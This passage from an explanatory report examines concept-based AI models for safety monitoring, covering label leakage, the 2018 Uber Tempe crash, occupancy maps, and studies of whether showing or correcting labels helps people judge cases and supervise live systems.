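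With the MIT method, predictions that used three to five concepts were more accurate with real concepts than with random words. With ten or more, accuracy was about the same. A short explanation from this model is therefore better evidence that the names matter than a long one, but random words did much better than chance even when only a few were used.

Concept names can also be wrong. Some minor concepts for ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting around the mole. De Santis and colleagues also point out that nobody has a systematic way to check whether a concept model detects its concepts as intended or through chance associations.

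Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar problem with other automatic methods. When software labelled the concepts in their robot pictures, a bottleneck model classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. Correcting at most one concept per robot lowered accuracy to 60.8%, and correcting all of them lowered it to 53.6%, barely better than guessing.

To find out why, they rounded the models' concept values to yes or no. This changed none of the concept answers, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on the exact numbers, just as the loading-bay predictor relies on the difference between 0.62 and 0.68. A site could run the same test on a labelled monitor before trusting its operators' corrections.

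### Copying a black box's shortcuts

A bottleneck that learns from a black box can also learn its bad habits. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, train a small bottleneck to imitate a black-box "teacher". They start with thousands of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, software finds the images on which the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, and looks for features in the parts of those images that influence only the teacher. It then adds the feature that best explains the remaining difference. If $R$ is that difference across all images and $c_j$ lists how strongly feature $j$ is active in each, the feature's score is

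$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

On six image datasets, the bottleneck came within about two percentage points of the teacher's accuracy or exceeded it. On five of them, it used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a simple classifier built on all the features.

This score does not measure whether the teacher reaches correct answers for the right reasons. Stammer and colleagues warn that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the bottleneck will reproduce it. Suppose the teacher is the score monitor that learned to associate danger with the forklift's flashing beacon. A beacon feature would explain much of the teacher's behaviour, so the software would probably select it early.

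Stammer and colleagues expect such shortcuts to be easier to spot when a person has only a few dozen concepts to review. A safety officer who saw a feature named "flashing amber light" would probably remove it. But if the beacon flashed in every clip of a moving forklift, the feature might be named "moving forklift", and the officer would approve it. The researchers favour methods that name a feature by editing images to test what it responds to, which could reveal the mistake.

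### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Labels are expensive, so lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere else. For example, a model without the concept "scales" will have trouble identifying reptiles unless it can get that information another way.

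In this view, leakage is "benign" if the model's extra values hold the information about the answer that the named concepts lack, and if the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. At the loading bay, an unnamed value could hold the time of day, leaving "moving" to describe only movement. Confirming that the forklift is moving would then no longer change the model's estimate of the time.

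To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the error that remains after every concept has its true value to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

In one experiment, a model had only 22 named concepts for identifying 200 bird species, but it could also use 500 unnamed values. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model that used only the named concepts. Both models detected those concepts about equally well. Correcting the first model's concepts also improved its answers.

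Critics say that leakage makes such models uninterpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that these critics rarely define "uninterpretable" in a testable way. For each species, the leaky model shared on average 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs with the non-leaky model. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0.

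This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its named concepts normally, but it doesn't show what the other 500 values contribute. The leaky model was right and the other model was wrong on at least a quarter of the test birds, and the 22 named concepts can't fully explain those successes.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. The designers of a safety monitor can't do that, because the flashing beacon could be among the 500 unnamed values. A separate channel for unnamed information is still safer than a hidden one, since engineers can switch it off and measure how much the output changes.

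Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, weaken the case further in a later paper, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that a model can meet one of the two conditions exactly and the other almost exactly, yet perform much worse after a correction. A correction changes a named concept but leaves the unnamed values unchanged, which may produce a combination that was absent from the predictor's training data.

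The problem is most relevant to people who correct only a few labels, as a busy operator would. Verghese and colleagues trained bird models with 50 concepts each and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 usually helped, but 91% of the orders passed through at least one stage at which the model was worse off than with no corrections. The researchers therefore added a penalty for every single correction that increases the error:

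$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\, 0)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the error after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51%, and the remaining harm was usually very mild. It also reduced the average worst increase in error by 93%, with almost no effect on accuracy. Harm was more common when the named concepts left out more of what the task required.

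### When no label fits

Correcting labels cannot add one that is missing from the list. In another version of the robot experiment, a robot's type depended partly on whether its feet were pointy or flat. The training pictures included six kinds of foot, and the concept list named those six instead of "pointy" and "flat". In the test, 40% of the robots had other kinds of feet. All six foot labels were correctly "no" for these robots, so the predictor had no information about whether their feet were pointy or flat.

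Even with every label correct, the bottleneck model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. A model with the right concept, whether the feet were pointy or flat, scored 91% and 93% respectively. Keeping learned features alongside the labels didn't solve the problem. In one design, the features contained the missing foot shape, but in a form that a predictor trained on the familiar feet couldn't use reliably.

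### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions from its data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

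| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
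| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The changing labels did their damage through the path predictions. The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. But whenever an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its previous positions. Working out a velocity from positions takes at least two of them:

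$$v = \frac{p_t - p_{t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

After most label changes, the system therefore treated her as standing still. When a label lasted long enough, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It did not predict that she would enter the car's path until just over a second before impact.

Even the correct label might not have been enough. The system gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, and she was crossing away from one. It could have predicted her crossing from her speed and direction only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking, although Uber's test drivers said they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

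The car had detected her early enough to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. From 20 m/s, or about 45 mph, the stopping distance would have been roughly

$$\left(20 \times 1.4 - \frac{5 \times 1.4^3}{6}\right) + \frac{15.1^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 42 \text{ m}$$

The car covered that distance in about 2.1 seconds. At the last moment the car could have stopped within those limits, the system was labelling her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

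When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. The system then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The NTSB named the human operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, rather than the labels, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

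Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version included several changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much each one helped.

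The crash supports the complaint that a fixed list of categories can fail when someone falls between two of them, such as a person walking a bicycle. But the logged labels helped investigators trace the failure to a design decision.

### Detecting things without a name for them

The simplest remedy is a class for unknown obstacles. Uber's system already had one, called "other", but it assigned no goal to objects in that class, treated them as static, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. An "unknown" label is useful only if the system tracks the object's movement and has a cautious rule for unknown objects.

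If an autonomous forklift assumes that any unknown object could start moving in any direction at 2 m/s, then over three seconds it must avoid a six-metre radius around each one, an area of about 113 square metres. A few unfamiliar crates could bring a loading bay to a halt. If the forklift instead assumes that unknown objects stay put, it repeats Uber's mistake. A system with an "unknown" class therefore loses either availability or some safety, because it needs to know what something is to predict what it will do.

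An occupancy map avoids the question of names altogether. Software divides the space around a machine into small cells and estimates the chance that each one contains something solid. A common method adds up the evidence from successive readings as log-odds:

$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the cell is occupied, based on the latest reading alone. If a cell starts at 50% and three independent readings each give 70%, the combined estimate is about 93%. The calculation is the same for a worker, a pallet or a woman pushing a bicycle, and the estimate doesn't reset when a classifier changes an object's label. A basic map records only where things are, so it also needs an estimate of motion. With one, the map in Tempe could have shown something solid moving across the lanes.

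The map doesn't record what objects are, so it can't support rules that treat workers and pallets differently. It also misses hazards that take up almost no space, such as spilled oil. Engineers can combine the map with an object list, as Buerkle and colleagues did with their lidar check, but any rule that uses object names still depends on the list.

Open-vocabulary vision-language models allow an almost unlimited range of labels. Many turn a phrase and a region of an image into embeddings and measure how similar the two are. A site could add "person pushing a bicycle" or "strap hanging from a load" by typing the words, without collecting new training images.

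These models lose some of the reliability of a fixed list that engineers have tested. De Santis and colleagues compared their method with one that uses an open-vocabulary detector, Grounding DINO, to label training images. They measured how often each trained model ranked an image with a concept above an image without it, where guessing would give 50%. On bird concepts, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels scored 62% and theirs scored 90%. The comparison is rough, because the two methods used different concepts and neither had true labels to check against. Some of the concepts that a language model wrote for skin lesions, such as "warm to the touch", could not be seen in a picture.

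The vision-language model in Toledo's driving tests was also slow, needing more than five seconds per image, almost as long as the time between detection and impact in Tempe. A faster model would still need a separate tracker, because with thousands of possible names it could label the same woman a "cyclist" in one frame, a "pedestrian" in the next and a "person with a bicycle" after that. A system that discarded her previous positions at each change would fail in the same way as Uber's.

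## Do labels help people judge single cases?

People usually judge a single case better with a model's help than alone. Showing them the labels behind the model's answer has added little benefit on average, though it sometimes helps them notice that the model is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people classified emails, birds or medical images one at a time. The closest equivalent at the loading bay is a safety officer reviewing last week's clips to decide which were near misses.

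### What a fair test compares

Suppose the site wants to know whether labels help its safety officers do this. It can't find out by comparing officers who use the labelled monitor with officers who use nothing, because any improvement might come from the monitor's verdict alone. A fair test needs four groups:

| Group | What the officers get | What the group shows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The clip | How well people do alone |
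| Verdict only | The clip and the model's verdict, "near miss" or "harmless" | What the model's answer adds |
| Visible labels | The clip, the verdict and the labels behind it | What reading the labels adds |
| Correctable labels | The same, but officers can change a label and see the new verdict | What corrections add |

The site also needs separate scores for the clips that the model gets right and the clips that it gets wrong. If the model is right on a share $a$ of the clips, and officers are right on a share $r$ of those and a share $w$ of the others, then

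$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,w$$

Someone who always follows the model has $r = 1$ and $w = 0$. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so both numbers must be high.

Suppose the model is right on 80% of clips. Officers who see only its verdict have $r = 0.85$ and $w = 0.55$, so they are right 79% of the time. Labels make the model more convincing, so officers who see them have $r = 0.95$ and $w = 0.25$. These officers are right 81% of the time, but they accept 75% of the model's mistakes instead of 45%. If those mistakes are missed dangers, the labels have probably made the site less safe.

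Some studies don't measure $w$. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested explanations only on cases where the advice was correct, so a participant who followed all the advice without thinking would have got a perfect score.

### Emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that used the four-group comparison. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of birds into Le Conte's sparrows and Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items, of which the model had classified eight correctly and two incorrectly. Nobody found out during the study whether their answers were right.

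The model was a concept bottleneck model with six yes-or-no labels for each task. The email labels included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird labels included "striped chest" and "white throat". The researchers chose tasks that differ in how familiar they are and how easily people can agree on the labels. Most people have seen fraudulent emails but may disagree about whether a message has an "operational tone", while few know a Le Conte's sparrow but almost anyone can see whether its chest is striped. When two of the researchers labelled the items independently, they agreed on 90% of the bird labels and 74% of the email labels.

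| Group | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Verdict only | 81% | 79% |
| Visible labels | 83% | 82% |
| Correctable labels | 83% | 83% |

People judging emails did significantly better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, while people judging birds did so only with the two kinds that included labels. But neither group with labels did significantly better overall than the verdict-only group in either study. The differences were between two and four percentage points, and each group had only 85 to 95 people, so the studies could have missed a small benefit.

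The researchers in the bird study also excluded 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 were in the group with no help and only nine were in the group with correctable labels. The researchers suspect that people who saw no text beside the pictures overlooked the checks, which were written instructions. If the checks instead removed careless people, the remaining members of the unaided group were unusually attentive, and the study may understate how much the model helped.

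### When the model is wrong

The best result for labels comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw labels classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. These made up two in ten emails, so the 13-point gain adds less than three points to overall accuracy.

People with no help did about as well on the misclassified emails as people with visible labels. This suggests that seeing the verdict alone led people to repeat the model's mistakes and that adding labels offset this effect, but the evidence is weak. The gain from visible labels was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and all the misclassified emails came from a pool of six. The group with correctable labels saw the same labels but did not do significantly better than the verdict-only group.

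There was no such benefit on the birds that the model misclassified. Bogani and colleagues report 60% accuracy on these birds for people with correctable labels. The published averages imply roughly 69% for people with no help, 55% with the verdict only and 50% with visible labels. None of these differences is statistically significant. On the birds that the model got right, accuracy was 74% with no help, 85% with the verdict only, 90% with visible labels and 89% with correctable labels. In this study, visible labels may have made people more willing to follow the model without helping them recognise its mistakes.

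How much it matters that people catch mistakes depends on how many mistakes there are. The researchers deliberately gave participants a model that was wrong 20% of the time. On its full set of 1,000 test emails, the same model was right 92.3% of the time. In the experiment, people with visible labels were right on about 87% of the emails that the model got right. If they did equally well on ordinary emails, their overall accuracy would be

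$$0.923 \times 0.87 + 0.077 \times 0.68 \approx 0.855$$

People who saw only the verdict would score almost the same, because the labels help with so few emails. Both groups would do worse than someone who accepted the model's answer every time. The estimate may be too low, because about half of the emails the researchers chose had fooled at least one person in an earlier test.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to reduce accuracy when the AI alone was better than the person, and to improve it when the person alone was better. Whether the system explained its answers made no significant difference.

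### Who corrects the labels

Many people never use the option to correct a label. In the group that Bogani and colleagues allowed to correct labels, 31 of 87 people in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study changed nothing. Leaving these people out raised the group's accuracy on birds from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the verdict-only group's 79%.

That comparison is no longer between randomly chosen groups. The averages imply that the 30 people who changed nothing scored about 77%. Correcting labels may have helped the others, but people who bother to correct labels may also look harder at the birds, and the verdict-only group still included its less careful members. The researchers reply that the same exclusion did not produce a comparable gain on emails, so self-selection is unlikely to be the full explanation. This is reasonable, but extra care might also make more difference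 with an unfamiliar bird than with a familiar kind of email.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between single items. People were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed a label and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

The changes were also less accurate than a designer might hope. In the bird study, people changed 33% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. In the email study, they changed 22% of the wrong labels and 9% of the right ones. With yes-or-no labels, changing a wrong one fixes it and changing a right one breaks it. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong to begin with, $h$ the share of wrong labels that people change, and $b$ the share of right labels that they change. The changes leave fewer wrong labels than before only if

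$$e\,h > (1-e)\,b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e > \frac{b}{h+b}$$

This is about 13% for the birds and 29% for the emails. Suppose the labelled monitor at the loading bay gets 5% of its labels wrong, or 50 out of 1,000. At the rates in the bird study, safety officers would correct about 17 of the 50 wrong labels but change about 48 correct labels to wrong ones.

The real result would probably be better than that, because some of the changes were experiments rather than corrections. The researchers had invited participants to switch labels on and off to see how this affected the verdict. But a site that saved every change as training data would need a way to separate the corrections from the experiments.

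### Corrections by software and by people

Researchers often measure the value of corrections by having software make them, as Koh and colleagues did, so the results don't account for human mistakes. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) report gains of 12 to 14 percentage points from what they call "human intervention", but software made those changes too.

Their system has a vision-language model describe an image, deletes any class names from the description, and gives the text to a classifier that never receives the image. To test corrections, the researchers took images from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong. They then added to each description the one phrase that the classifier associated most strongly with the correct class.

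| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy with the added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

This shows that the classifier responds to words in the description, as it should, but not that people could achieve the same gains, because the software chose each phrase by looking up the right answer. It also added the phrase whether or not the feature was visible in the picture. The equivalent at the loading bay would be to add "worker, within 2 m of, forklift" to the labels of every clip that ended in an accident, then count the additional alarms.

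With Bogani and colleagues' bird model, accuracy was much higher after simulated label corrections than after human ones. On 59 test photographs, the model was right 81.4% of the time with its own labels and 100% of the time when these were replaced with the recorded true labels. People who could correct the labels were right only 83% of the time, on a set of birds where the model alone scored 80%. Part of the gap arises because the recorded labels list each species' typical features, which nearly gives away the answer.

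With emails, giving the model the true labels raised its accuracy only from 92.3% to about 93%, so most of its mistakes must have had causes other than wrong labels. This may be why people who changed email labels did no better than people who left them alone. Before building a correction screen, a site could give its own model the true labels and see whether the verdicts improve.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, looked at what human corrections did to the model's own answers. They ran two studies:

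- Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged ten pictures of skin lesions, which showed either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model had 22 concepts and was right about seven of the ten pictures.
- In the lay study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game blackjack with advice from a model. One version of the model chose the best move about 99% of the time. The researchers made the other less accurate, about 81%, by training it on aces and sevens drawn in a different style.

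People's corrections mostly made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 corrections changed the diagnosis. The exception was the weaker blackjack model, whose answers improved or at least got no worse. The researchers think the models weighted the concepts differently than people would, so a person could fix the concept that seemed most important and see no effect. Many of the changes were also exploratory. In the blackjack study, people later reversed 60 of their 243.

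### What the missing groups would have shown

The blackjack study found a benefit from visible labels. With the accurate model, players who saw the concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the advice. With the weaker model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The overall difference was statistically significant, although each group had only 13 people. Players who made corrections did not do significantly better than the others.

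No group played without the model throughout. Everyone played one unaided game and scored 74.4% on average, but it was always the first game, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. Bogani and colleagues also criticise the sliders that players used to correct the concepts. A concept such as "the dealer's card is worth ten" is either true or false, so it is hard to know what setting it to 0.6 would mean.

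The dermatology study is closer to real work but gives less evidence about labels, because all twelve doctors had labels they could correct. Half of them also had heat maps. Doctors who made corrections were right 78.6% of the time, and doctors who made none were right 78.0% of the time. Without the other three groups, the study can't show whether these doctors would have done as well alone.

Furby and colleagues argue that corrections helped the doctors trust the model the right amount. When doctors left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. When they made corrections, they agreed with its original answer 66% of the time, which is closer to its accuracy.

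But agreeing at the right rate is different from agreeing on the right cases. A doctor who agreed with this model on a random 70% of pictures would be right only

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$$

of the time. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since doctors have more reason to change the concepts when they already disagree with the diagnosis.

### Explanations for doctors

Larger studies of dermatologists have included a stage where doctors saw the diagnosis without the reasons. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for recognised features of melanoma, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation names the features and outlines them.

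The researchers tested it with 116 clinicians. Average accuracy, counting melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 66.2% with no help and 72.3% with the system's diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant further improvement. Explanations made the clinicians about 12% more confident in their own diagnoses, and their trust in the system's decisions rose by about 18%.

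More confidence without more accuracy could be a problem if people become more attached to wrong answers. Clinicians agreed with 63% of the system's mistakes when they saw only the diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw the explanation. The increase could be due to chance, but the results are also consistent with an increase of up to 11 percentage points.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) got better results with a later version. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images while a camera tracked their eyes. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation added, a significant difference. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

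The researchers suggest that this version succeeded partly because it showed only the explanation in which the system was most confident, while the earlier one showed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The newer system was also more accurate, and the dermatologists had less to do because they no longer had to rate their confidence and trust.

However, the dermatologists judged the same 16 images twice, always with the explanations the second time, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. A fairer design would give half the dermatologists the explanations first, or have a control group see the images twice without any. The newer system also has an extra output layer that the researchers trained partly on images without feature labels, so its diagnosis may no longer depend only on the named features. If so, the explanation would not be fully causally faithful.

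The eye tracking shows that explanations take effort to use. Without explanations, dermatologists fixed their eyes on about 20 points on the screen when they disagreed with the system, compared with 14 when they agreed. With explanations, these numbers rose to about 23 and 17.

Heat maps have mostly done no better than named features. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, notes that doctors generally rate heat maps favourably. But in one of the more rigorous studies it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI system's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. When the heat map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

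In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest x-rays. Some cases came with predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. The clinicians alone were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps therefore prevented little of the loss in accuracy, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

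Labels might expose a biased model more clearly than heat maps do. A doctor who read "patient over 80" as the only reason for diagnosing pneumonia would probably object. But this would work only if the model had a label for age. Without one, a biased model might display "cloudy patch in lung" instead.

In all these experiments, doctors judged images or written cases, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. A clinical trial could show whether doctors still read the explanations on a busy day, months after the system was installed.

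### Trust after seeing the labels

Bogani and colleagues' participants did not trust the model more when they could see its labels, unlike the dermatologists in the 2024 study. Those who corrected labels rated the model lower than the verdict-only group did on one of eight questions, about whether it could do the task better than a novice. One possible reason is that they had seen it make obvious mistakes, such as missing a striped chest.

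Lower trust is useful if it leads people to reject the model's wrong answers rather than its correct ones. A follow-up analysis of the bird study covered birds that the model had classified correctly despite getting some labels wrong. More wrong labels seemed to make people who could only view the labels more likely to reject the correct answer, but did not have this effect on people who could also change them. This finding is tentative, because no bird had more than two wrong labels and the trend among people who could only view the labels was not significant by itself. Still, it suggests that correcting labels can be useful even when it doesn't improve the verdict. A safety officer who sees "forklift, state, parked" beside a moving forklift could correct the label, see that the verdict was still "near miss", and stop worrying about the mistake.

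The display could also confuse people. The model used the strength of each label, but the screen showed only whether the label was present, so the researchers had to warn participants that two items with identical labels might get different verdicts. The small bottleneck model at the loading bay has the same problem.

### How much people can take in

An older set of experiments suggests that seeing how a model works can distract people from the case in front of them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw the model as a black box, while others saw how it calculated the price from either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in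 behaviour came from the presentation.

People who saw the two-feature calculation were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. The model priced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the calculation were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who saw a black box.

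The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had kept people from noticing the odd layout. To test this, they added a message that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another version, people made their own estimate before they saw the model. Those who could see the calculation then corrected the model's mistakes better than the people who saw it in the earlier experiments.

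The number of labels matters too. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that explanations became much less useful in practice beyond 32 concepts, while many methods use hundreds. Bogani and colleagues used only six labels for this reason. A scene graph can easily exceed 32, because nine objects form 36 pairs and each pair could have a relation. A monitor could display only the labels that triggered the alarm, but then an officer would have no full list to check for anything missing.

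Both remedies for the apartment model would suit the review of near misses. Suppose a clip shows a truck pulling away too early, but every label on the screen concerns workers on foot. Software could compare the clip's embedding with those of earlier clips and flag it as unusual, even if no label described what was odd about it. The officer could also watch each clip and record a judgement before the labels appeared. This would slow the review, but it would give the site a record of how well its officers judge clips without labels.

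## Do labels help people supervising a live system?

There is less evidence about whether labels help someone supervising a moving forklift, who can't pause the scene to check them, than about whether they help a safety officer reviewing recorded clips. The most direct evidence comes from a self-driving test car whose safety driver could better predict its behaviour after seeing the concepts behind its decisions. The researchers didn't measure whether this prevented accidents, and experiments with other kinds of display have had mixed results.

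### Little time and long quiet periods

The alarm at the loading bay sounds when a worker is within two metres of a moving forklift. Suppose the forklift is heading for the worker at 2 m/s and needs 1.3 metres to stop. That leaves 0.7 metres, or about a third of a second, for the operator to press the stop button. Nobody can read a label and react in that time, so the forklift needs automatic braking.

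A person could help if the warning came earlier. A warning at eight metres would give the operator about 3.3 seconds. If it takes one second to notice the alarm, 1.5 seconds to read "worker, within 8 m of, forklift" and find the worker, and half a second to press the button, the operator responds in three seconds, just in time. If the screen shows only a score and finding the worker takes 2.5 seconds, the operator is too late. An operator who presses the button without reading needs only 1.5 seconds. So labels help here only if the operator insists on knowing the reason before acting, and a screen with ten statements would take too long to read.

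Most of a shift contains no emergency, which makes it hard to stay attentive. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) draws on such work and argues that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly.

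Drivers have the same difficulty. Streetsblog's *Study* (2020) describes research in which IIHS and MIT filmed people in cars with driver assistance and found that they disengaged as they got used to it. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) cites simulator studies and analyses of real collisions in which drivers who didn't expect an accident intervened late or failed to avoid it. Drivers who knew a hazard was likely paid less attention to other tasks.

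Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limitations. These drivers had seen the object but had not understood that they needed to act. A label could conceivably help, for example by showing that the car had not detected anything ahead.

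### Why most alarms are false

An eight-metre warning would sound more often than a two-metre one, and most of the extra alarms would be false. Even an accurate monitor has this problem when hazards are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of the clips from the loading bay show a hazard, and that the monitor detects 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless clips. Out of 100,000 clips:

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
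|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.087$$

Only about 9% of the alarms are real. Detecting every hazard would raise this to only 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

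If each clip lasts ten seconds and the camera runs all day, the operator gets about 95 alarms a day, or one every 15 minutes, and about 86 of them are false. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model was right about eight items in ten.

Labels are therefore useful largely because they help the operator dismiss false alarms quickly. An operator given only a score of 0.87 has to search the whole picture before concluding that nothing is wrong. If the alarm instead shows "worker, within 2 m of, forklift" and a box around the supposed worker, the operator can see at once that the box contains a coat on a hook. If this cuts the time per false alarm from 30 seconds to five, it saves about 36 minutes a day.

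Quick dismissal is harmful if the operator sometimes dismisses a real alarm. Suppose the score monitor raises the alarm and a separate label display mislabels a crouching worker as a pallet. If labels like this lead the operator to dismiss 10% of real alarms, 9.5 more hazards per 100,000 clips go unanswered. The monitor itself misses five, so the total left unanswered nearly triples, to 14.5. A site that measured only how fast its operators cleared alarms would record an improvement despite these extra unanswered hazards.

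Whether the operator should investigate at all depends on the cost of responding. If stopping the forklift costs $C_s$ and failing to stop it for a real hazard costs $C_h$, stopping is worthwhile when

$$0.087 \times C_h > 0.913 \times C_s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad C_h > 10.5\, C_s$$

Injuring a worker is far worse than ten brief stops, so the forklift should stop for every alarm, and the operator can use the labels to decide when to restart it. Labels matter more before responding when the response is disruptive, such as evacuating a building.

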